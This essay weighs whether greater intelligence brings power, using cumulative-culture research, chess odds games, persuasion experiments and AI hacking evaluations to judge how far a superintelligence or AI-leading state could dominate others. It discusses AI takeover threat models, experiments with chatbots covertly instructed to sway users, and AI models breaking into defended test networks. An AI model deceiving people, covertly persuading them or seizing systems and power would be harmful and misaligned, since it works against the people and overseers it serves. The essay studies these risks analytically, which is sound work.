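The usual alternative explanation is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations, so that a group knows more than any member could discover alone. Many animals have culture in a simpler sense. Chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stones for over 4,000 years, according to *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, but they have not invented a purpose-built tool for it.

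The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the fullest version of this account in the book *The Secret of Our Success*. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, summarize Henrich's view as being that humans dominate most of the creatures around them because of the technology and institutions that cumulative culture produced, rather than the "smartness" of individual humans.

In a 2012 experiment, Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and colleagues used a puzzle box to look for the origins of this difference. They gave the box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. It had three stages to solve in order, each harder than the last and with a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. No capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two members reached it within two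 and a half hours. The successful children imitated one another, gave each other instructions and sometimes handed over the stickers they had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this.

The puzzle box only partly reproduces cumulative culture. *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning* (2020) argues that the task fits a definition based on process, in which learners build on earlier steps, but not the common definition based on product, which requires a result that no individual could invent alone. A clever child might have opened all three stages without help. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner thought it too early to say that chimpanzees had no cumulative culture.

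Chimpanzees seem reluctant to give up a method that works. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box and then saw a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Few switched while the old way still worked. When the researchers made the old way much less efficient, most of those that had watched a skilled chimpanzee changed their methods. So apes have some ability to adopt better methods from each other, but use it mainly when they have to.

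### How many learners does a skill need?

If power comes from accumulated knowledge, how many people share it might matter as much as how clever they are. Henrich (2004) modeled this idea mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*.

Imagine a population of *N* people who learn a skill such as making fishing nets. Each learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most copies are worse than the original, and the typical copy falls short by an amount α (alpha). Copies also vary, because people misunderstand different things and a few make lucky mistakes. The letter β (beta) measures how widely they vary. If learners' results follow a particular skewed bell curve, called a Gumbel distribution, the best of *N* learners will on average stand β(ε + ln *N*) above the typical one. Here ln is the natural logarithm and ε is a constant, about 0.577. The next generation copies that best learner,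 so the average skill changes in each generation by

change in skill = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from bad copying, and the second is the gain from having many attempts and copying the best of them. Skill improves if the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is seven times as large as β, *N* has to exceed e^6.423, or about 616. A group of 2,000 learners would slowly get better at making nets, while a group of 300 equally intelligent learners would get worse, because it would too rarely produce anyone as good as the last generation's best. For a harder skill, with a ratio of 8, the threshold rises to about 1,670 learners, and with a ratio of 9 to about 4,550.

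Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more. The Tasmanians also seem to have lost things their ancestors had. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 in layers from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared around the same time.

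Henrich calculated from an estimated population of 4,000 that about 800 people of the right age and sex would have been learning any given skill. By the formula, 800 learners are enough to maintain a skill with a ratio of 7 but too few for one with a ratio of 8. So a small, isolated population should keep its simpler techniques and gradually lose the harder ones. The model assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, and the Tasmanians' simpler toolkit is not evidence about their intelligence.

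### The dispute over Tasmania

Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of this famous example. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Bone points were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians continued afterwards to make woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces, which are all harder to make. If people lose their hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes before they stopped making bone points.

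Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. They say that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference in simulations where children learn only from parents or copy whatever is most common. They also reviewed eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other explanation for complex tools. Two supported population size. In four of the other six, the only thing that predicted complex tools was environmental risk, such as the chance that food would run out.

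Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied the same year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the best performer only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to avoid losing it stays the same. They cited evidence that foragers learn from outstanding hunters as well as from their fathers, and laboratory experiments in which larger groups built up more skill. They also argued that the negative studies measured the wrong population, because a census counts the members of one community, while a community of 500 in regular contact with its neighbours may be learning from thousands of people. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, and Vaesen and colleagues later published a further reply.

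Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a finding that more than two-thirds of tests so far fail to support the population-size hypothesis. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* lists evidence on both sides. For example, larger populations on Pacific islands had more complex toolkits, but music doesn't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and some theorists think that how people are connected matters more than how many there are.

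The critics seem right that Tasmania is weak support for the model, and that population size alone predicts little. But the dispute is about what makes accumulated knowledge grow or shrink. Vaesen and colleagues don't suggest that each Tasmanian invented the canoe independently, and their own explanations, such as specialization, also depend on people learning from one another.

### Intelligence as a condition for culture

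Defenders of the gorilla analogy can accept nearly all of this and reply that the capacity for culture is itself a form of intelligence. A chimpanzee raised among books would not learn to read. Toddlers beat chimpanzees by 86 per cent to 10 at learning from a demonstration, which itself takes mental ability. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, which compared learning strategies in a tournament, suggests why other animals so rarely improve on what they inherit. Refining a behaviour often isn't worth the effort, and judging when it is probably takes mental abilities that few animals have.

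This reply is correct, and Bostrom's account of human history already included it. Intelligence was necessary for human dominance, but the long period before farming shows that it wasn't sufficient. Chapman's objection therefore refutes the claim that intelligence alone makes a cleverer mind powerful, but not the claim that a cleverer mind with access to accumulated knowledge might become powerful.

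AI systems have that access from the start, and developers can copy a trained system exactly and run many copies. In Henrich's formula, exact copying would reduce α to zero, so even a single learner would lose no skill. But if all the copies also made the same guesses, β would be zero too, and skill would not improve however many copies were running. The model's gains come from learners who try different things. A million identical AI engineers might be worth much less than a million human ones unless they explored different ideas, tested them and shared what worked. They could do this very quickly, but running many copies doesn't guarantee that they would.

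Patel told Clearer Thinking about an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope that draws a different conclusion from the same facts. Pope thinks human power grew suddenly because humans had long been clever but unable to keep what they learned, and they could do far more once they were able to keep it. AI has never had that handicap, since developers can train each new model on the old data and add more. So AI may have no similar store of unused ability, and the rise of humans would be a poor reason to expect a sudden rise of AI. This is a fair point about one possible cause of a sudden rise, but it doesn't rule out others.

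To fit the evidence, the second premise of the analogy should say that humans have power over gorillas because very large numbers of humans learn from one another, work together and keep what they learn, while gorillas hardly do so at all. This version still supports concern about AI, and may fit AI better than the original, since AI systems can be numerous and can share knowledge faster than people can. It does not support the idea that one brilliant machine could outwit the world by thought alone.

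The new premise gives a country less reason to expect that AI would let it dominate another. Gorillas had no stored knowledge to counter ours, but two hostile states start with most of the same science, and each already has millions of people who specialize and cooperate. The leading state's AI would have to produce a large body of new knowledge that the rival couldn't discover, buy or steal in time.

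### Species that humans don't control

The least intelligent species are often the hardest for humans to control, which suggests that greater intelligence does not reliably bring control. Malaria, a disease caused by a parasite that mosquitoes carry, killed about 610,000 people in 2024 by the World Health Organization's estimate, most of them young children in Africa. The organization began a worldwide campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, relying heavily on the insecticide DDT, but gave up that goal in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had evolved resistance. Rats evolved resistance to warfarin, a poison that prevents blood from clotting. It came into wide use against them around 1950, and by 1958 farmers in Scotland were finding rats that could survive it.

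Viruses have no minds, yet the World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Humans have eradicated only two infectious diseases, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it infected only humans, showed on the skin and had a vaccine that gave long-lasting protection.

Gorillas are far more intelligent than rats, but they are in far more danger from humans. A female gorilla has one infant every four to six years, while a pair of rats can have dozens of young in a single year. Gorillas are also large, few and easy to find. The big animals that died out when humans spread across the world also tended to breed slowly. These traits seem to predict how well a species survives alongside humans better than its intelligence does.

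Despite these failures, rats have no say in what humans do, and several countries have eliminated malaria through years of steady work. Conservationists cleared the island of South Georgia of rats by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters. Genetic engineering may one day eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and a superintelligence might find a way sooner. But the examples show that greater intelligence does not by itself let one side get its way quickly and easily.

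Military forces vary in the same traits. An aircraft carrier is large, costly and slow to replace, so it resembles a gorilla in these respects. Cheap drones, missile launchers that move between tunnels, and soldiers hidden in a city are more like rats. Unlike rats, the commanders of these forces can also change tactics on purpose instead of waiting for evolution. A country with much better AI might therefore sink a rival's carriers more easily than it could find all of the rival's drones.

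## Does greater intelligence bring greater power among humans?

Dwarkesh Patel started a May 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast from the observation that the best reasoners mostly don't run governments and armies. This suggests that reasoning ability doesn't reliably bring power among humans.

### Why the best reasoners are not in charge

Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by the same definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The claim that intelligence brings power is true but uninformative under this definition, as it is under AISafety.info's broad one.

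A narrower definition, such as skill at abstract reasoning, makes the statement informative but doubtful. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates even more weakly with this kind of intelligence than with height, which fits his view that power comes mostly from authority and trust. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president great authority. AI companies, meanwhile, are making their systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which has little to do with authority. Patel doesn't deny that a machine could have a politician's skills and drives.

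For decades, nearly every young man in Sweden took the same intelligence test before military service, so researchers can partly check whether men who scored higher gained more power. Renée Adams and colleagues reported in 2018 that the median head of a large Swedish company had scored higher than about 83 per cent of men. About one man in six scored higher than a typical chief executive, and almost none of those men run large companies. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish politicians also score above the people they represent. Intelligence seems to help people reach powerful positions, but there are far more clever people than positions, and who gets them also depends on other things.

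### Individuals and groups

Patel then discusses the economist Garett Jones's claim that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, but a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The explanation is that intelligence benefits other people too. Smarter societies cooperate more, save more and can organize work as complicated as making semiconductors. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build a global empire.

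Research on individuals supports Jones. In 2007, Tarmo Strenze combined dozens of long-term studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between intelligence test scores and later income, which means the scores account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in income. In 2023, Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues found that among men in Sweden, scores rose with pay only up to about €60,000 a year. The top 1 per cent of earners had scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them.

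The evidence about countries is much worse. Much of it comes from tables that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. They had test results for 81 countries and estimated the averages of 104 others from those of similar or neighbouring countries. Some samples were tiny or unrepresentative, and critics traced the figure for Equatorial Guinea to children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put the average for sub-Saharan Africa at about 82, not below 70 as Lynn and Vanhanen had. Even perfect data would leave the direction of cause unclear, because rich countries have more schooling and better health, which raise test scores.

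Laboratory experiments provide better support for Jones's explanation. In a study published in 2019, Eugenio Proto and colleagues sorted volunteers into groups by test score. Members of each group then played many rounds of a game in which two players do best over time by cooperating, but either can gain immediately by cheating. The groups cooperated about equally at first, but cooperation then became almost universal in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones.

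Intelligence therefore probably does more for groups than for individuals, though we can't tell from the national IQ tables how much more. On balance, this strengthens the case for AI dominance in a contest between states, because a government already has the authority and money that Trevithick lacked, and AI would give it the equivalent of something like a few million people with his ability.

Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world. A country that became powerful through such companies would resemble nineteenth-century Britain, which had both the inventors and the world's largest navy.

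### Are human differences too small to be a guide?

Several readers who replied to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought Patel drew conclusions from too narrow a range of intelligence. One wrote that all humans have fairly similar intelligence, so they have to rely on each other to get anything done. Another thought humans and superintelligence might be better compared to lions and humans than to Trump and a physicist.

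This is a good statistical objection. Among professional basketball players, height is a poor predictor of who earns the most because nearly all of them are tall, but it doesn't follow that a team of short players would do well. Similarly, a weak link between intelligence and power among people whose IQs mostly lie between 70 and 130 doesn't show what would happen far outside that range. The objection therefore removes a piece of evidence against the claim that power would keep increasing with intelligence, but it provides no evidence for that claim.

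Other readers questioned the distinction between individuals and groups. An AI can copy itself, and the copies can share what they remember, so a single AI is already a collective. It wouldn't need to win its colleagues' trust, because they would be versions of itself. The copies would still need to try different things, as Henrich's model of cumulative culture suggests, and to deal with humans who controlled the money, factories and weapons.

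The blog essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* describes "keyholder" power, which people gather by filling the world with locks to which they are the key. A billionaire, clever or not, can move a fortune with a signature. Intelligence is more like a hacker's ability to get past locks meant for someone else. In most situations power grows in proportion to the power someone already has, but a large enough gap in intelligence might allow sudden jumps. The essay also gives a reason for doubt, which is that no individual in history seems to have made a jump that large.

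In a war, both passwords and people's loyalties help stop one side from taking control of the other's forces. An AI that could take over a warship's computers would not gain command of its crew by doing so, although it might leave them unable to fight.

People who distinguish intelligence from power can still expect AI to become very powerful. Patel, for example, expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel 2026). His guest Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). Christiano also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it. If he is right, training on code might lead to power after all.

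### How competition limits genius

The political scientist Alex Weisiger gives a different reason for doubt. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that AGI would bring real military advantages, but that these are easy to overstate. Armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time.

Suppose an attacker can advance along a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The table gives invented numbers for the attacker's chance of success.

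| | Defender guards north | Defender guards south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack north | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Attack south | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If the defender always guards the north, the attacker will notice, go south and succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the defender always guards the south, the attacker will go north and succeed 90 per cent of the time. The defender can do better by choosing at random. If *q* is the probability that the defender guards the north, the attacker's chances are

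north: 0.2*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*) = 0.9 − 0.7*q*

south: 0.6*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.5*q*

These are equal when *q* is 2/3. A defender who guards the north two times in three therefore limits any attacker to about a 43 per cent chance of success, whether the attacker is a military genius or chooses the road by tossing a coin. The defender doesn't need to be a genius either, and only has to roll a die and follow the result. Game theorists call a plan like this a mixed strategy.

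Weisiger's historical case is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come and sent it through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had realized this sooner and moved troops there, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AI might have found the best available plan, but it would still have been a gamble.

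However, the 43 per cent depends on the defender playing well. A defender who guards each road half the time gives the attacker a 55 per cent chance in the north. People are bad at choosing randomly, and an AI could look for patterns in their past choices. If the AI could read the defender's orders in advance, it would always take the unguarded road. Against a defender who still guarded the north two times in three, it would succeed 70 per cent of the time (2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.9).

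Poker provides evidence of what such an advantage is worth. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker, a game of hidden cards in which good players have to bluff unpredictably. It lost many hands, but its small gains added up. An AI could gain in the same way from thousands of routine military decisions, such as where to send patrols. But a country makes its largest gambles only once or twice in a war, so a small advantage in each may not have time to add up.

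A more serious limit is that the result holds only for a fixed list of options. Suppose the attacker's engineers find a third road, over the mountains, with a 0.8 chance of success if nobody guards it and 0.1 if somebody does. A defender who doesn't know about the road will lose 80 per cent of the time. Once the defender learns of it, guarding the north about 51 per cent of the time, the mountains 37 per cent and the south 12 per cent reduces the attacker's chance to 54 per cent, which is still higher than the earlier 43 per cent. A new option therefore helps the attacker most while it is a surprise, but it still helps afterwards.

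Supporters of the strong version expect superintelligence to invent new options. Weisiger's argument is convincing about choices between known options but much less so about weapons nobody has thought of, which he admits nobody can predict. He answers that rivals develop counter-measures to anything that works, as in Ukraine. He also writes that on land "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense," so there may be no easy option to find.

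Weisiger thinks AI has its best chance in hacking, but he argues that even there it would have no reliable way into an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks. Attackers have occasionally broken into such systems. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB drive.

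AI would certainly decide faster than people, but Weisiger points out that many of the benefits of speed come well before AGI, so a rival with ordinary military AI would have them too. He also expects any effective system to become a target that its owner would have to keep replacing. Even a complete victory might not achieve its purpose. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military strength.

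Weisiger also expects a military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could exploit, at least at first. In 2022 researchers trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program found a way of surrounding KataGo's stones that KataGo failed to recognize as dangerous, and won more than 97 per cent of its games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play. But the researchers found the weakness by letting their program practise against KataGo, and a country at war might not have that kind of access to an enemy's secret system.

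### How much material can skill replace?

Chess players have since collected a good deal of evidence on how many pieces a much better player could do without, which the example of Magnus Carlsen left open. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, to play without one of its pieces, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs several versions on his home computers.

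The slowest and most careful test took place in Jerusalem in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which the program started without a rook and the humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. The humans' average rating was 2166, the level of a strong club player. Many grandmasters are rated around 2500, and the best players about 2800. The program won 18 games and lost five, playing quickly against up to a dozen opponents at once.

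Most of the other results come from blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, played matches against three versions of the program (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Other top-50 players had done even worse than Nakamura against the version that played without a knight, scoring 4 per cent in 80 games (Chessdom, *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*). In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to beat a version that gave up its queen while its opponent gave up a knight. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, eventually won the prize, and nobody else managed an even score at the same time limit (Leela Chess Zero, 2026, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*).

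| Program's handicap | Speed | Opponent | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Rook | Blitz | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Slow | Club players and masters, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Xiong | Lost 14–20 |
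| Queen | Bullet (about a minute each) | Nakamura | Match drawn |

These results would have surprised most players a few years ago. In early 2024 the developers thought the program playing without a queen was about as strong as an ordinary online player rated 1800, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. By December 2025 a human needed to be close to international master level, one step below grandmaster, to score evenly against it. The later estimate is for faster games, which favour the program, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement.

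More thinking time helps the chess player with more pieces, who only has to avoid mistakes, not find brilliant ideas. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when its program starts without a rook, a fair opponent in slow chess would be rated about 2400, yet in blitz the program beats players rated 2700. Similarly, a war that moved too fast for human commanders would favor the side with better AI, while a long one might give the larger side time to recover from its errors.

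The program avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated until the human makes a mistake. Kaufman explains that it avoids exchanges because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. The five humans who won in Jerusalem simplified the game into endings they could win, and each had an accuracy score of at least 97 per cent when they won. Similarly, a larger navy might do best by forcing exchanges with heavy losses that it could absorb and its rival couldn't.

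But the handicaps are small by military standards. Under the usual scoring, in which a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points besides the king. A player without a rook has 13 per cent fewer points, and one without a queen has 23 per cent fewer. A country with 100 warships facing 300 has 67 per cent fewer. The chess equivalent is starting with a king, a rook, a bishop and five pawns against a full set, and it is hard to imagine any program beating even a competent amateur from there. The point values are rough, and Kaufman thinks they suit the end of a game better than the beginning, but a more exact measure would not change the conclusion.

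War also differs from chess in ways that could favour either side. Commanders can't see the whole board as chess players do, so they have to guess where the enemy is. This helps a weaker force hide, though better AI might find it. Superintelligence might also invent a weapon that made most of the 300 ships useless, whereas a chess program can't invent a piece. Unlike a chess player, a country with large shipyards can replace its losses, so it may be able to make several serious mistakes and still win.

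### Persuasion as a route to power

If power comes from trust and authority, as Patel argues, an AI could gain it by being very good at winning people over. One of his readers imagined an election in which only one candidate could talk to every voter individually. But the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), predicted with Sayash Kapoor in 2025 that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

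In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against strong human opponents. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

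AI's advantage seems to come from producing many adequate arguments quickly rather than from finding exceptional ones. Its messages averaged 294 words and began to appear in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones.

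In another experiment, AI and canvassers asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over a control group, and the canvassers by about 7. A small charitable donation is only a mild test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since most donors probably approved of the cause. AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then.

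Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for their own purposes. After four weeks, they secretly told some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. At the end, some people with an ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation.

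The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034). In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by 1, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Four in ten targets of the hidden persuasion never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to prompt it. Those who did see it changed their opinions only slightly more, and they were more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

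The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained, though, and did not train the models to be more persuasive. A government less worried about being caught could be more aggressive, but Velez and colleagues argue that this would also make the effort easier to detect.

Evidence from outside experiments is more limited but agrees with the experimental evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of this persuasive power in the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising and did worse than the polls had predicted. That proves little, because many other things affect an election and advertisements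 don't show how persuasive AI is in conversation. It is more telling that only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) concludes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving would be useful to a campaign, but it would not let one country take control of another.

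The best argument that AI could make persuasion much stronger concerns honest persuasion. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both sides and using true evidence to prove that they do. A government could gain real power by using this ability to win allies and settle disputes. But a rival who accepted such a bargain would also be better off, so this kind of persuasion could not by itself produce the obedience that the strong version of the claim requires.

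An enemy's generals can also refuse to talk to a foreign chatbot, or may have no way of receiving its messages. The greater danger may be that an AI talks a single official, soldier or engineer with access to something important into betraying their country. Experiments that measure average changes of opinion among thousands of people can't show how often an AI could find and persuade such a person.

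## How could an AI lead be turned into military strength?

An AI in a data centre has to help build a weapon or a factory, or hack into a system, before it can affect a battle. Leopold Aschenbrenner's chapter on military power in Situational Awareness describes four ways an AI lead could become military strength. AI could speed up weapons research, hack into an enemy's forces, supply very large numbers of autonomous weapons, or make its owner's economy grow so fast that nobody else could match its output.

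Aschenbrenner mostly treats these routes as parts of a single leap, but they depend on different things and would take very different amounts of time. pimpale proposes asking of each route what materials it needs, how long someone would have to control the AI before the route produced results, and what the other side could do to stop it.

### Faster weapons research

In Aschenbrenner's account, billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night would make a century's worth of advances in military technology in less than ten years. At that pace, an army that started with horses and trenches would have modern tanks within a couple of years, and supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

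However, these scientists would speed up only some of the work. If a share *p* of a programme is work that AI can do, and AI does it *k* times faster, then

new time = old time × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. A missile might take 15 years to develop, with 60 per cent of that time spent on thinking work such as design, calculation and writing software. If AI does that part ten times faster, the total falls to 15 × (0.4 + 0.06) = 6.9 years. Even faster AI could save at most another 0.9 years, because the other work still takes six years. The table gives the total time in years if the other work also gets faster.

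| Speed of thinking work | Other work unchanged | Other work halved | Other work cut to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 10.5 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 times faster | 6.9 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 times faster | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

To fit a century of progress into a decade, programmes would have to take a tenth of the time they take now. If AI made the thinking a hundred times faster and nothing else changed, this would be possible only if thinking now took up about 91 per cent of a programme's time.

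Nobody has a good figure for how much weapons development time AI could save. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even a first usable version. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001 and flew the first aircraft in 2006. Test pilots made more than 9,000 flights before they finished the main development tests in 2018, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in 2024. Much of the delay came from design problems and late software, which good AI might have prevented, but it could have done less to shorten the flight testing.

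Simulation can replace some tests, but engineers first have to check the simulator against reality. The F-35's last trials took place in a simulator because no test range could reproduce the enemy defences that the aircraft was meant to face. The simulator was years late, and pilots finished the trials only in September 2023. Simulation has worked better for nuclear weapons. The United States has not exploded one since 1992 and relies on supercomputers to check that its warheads still work, but its scientists can compare their calculations with data from more than a thousand earlier explosions. An AI designing something completely new would have no such data.

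Factories also take time to build. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in only about three years, is the classic case of scientists changing a war. But the laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for about 4 per cent of the spending. More than 80 per cent went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced the uranium and plutonium. The project was quick partly because its managers built these plants before anyone had finished designing the bombs. Amdahl's law, as used here, assumes that one stage follows another, so a government willing to waste money on dead ends could move faster than the table shows.

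Some improvements need hardly any new hardware. In 1991 American engineers took about four weeks to produce a bomb for destroying deep bunkers, making the first ones out of old artillery barrels. Better software for a radar, a jammer or a missile's guidance system may need no factory, and a navy can install it on ships it already has. Faster research would probably affect improvements like these first, and it would make existing ships and aircraft more valuable.

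A rival might also be able to guess what the new weapons would be. pimpale expects AI to develop technologies that people already foresee before any that nobody has imagined, because the foreseeable ones are easier. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one, though he got the mechanism wrong.

### Breaking into the enemy's systems

Aschenbrenner also expects "superhuman hacking that can cripple much of an adversary's military force". Such hacking needs only computers and a way into the enemy's networks, and it can work across an ocean in seconds. More evidence emerged in 2026 for this route to military strength than for any other.

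In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means using the flaw to make the program do something its owner doesn't want. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

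The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of use of its model, Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that many people and other AI tools had already checked.

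Models have improved quickly since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks, and in April Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much better defended network in which the designers planted no vulnerabilities. Both OpenAI models took it over in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

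Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to break into the test network. At that price, attacking 10,000 such networks would cost about $1.7 million, less than a typical cruise missile. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the main protections in Windows, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. The computers also lacked the latest security updates, and a mistake in setting up a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

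Attacks outside the laboratory have been less impressive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited only known weaknesses, and the agency said good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though later tools might be stealthier.

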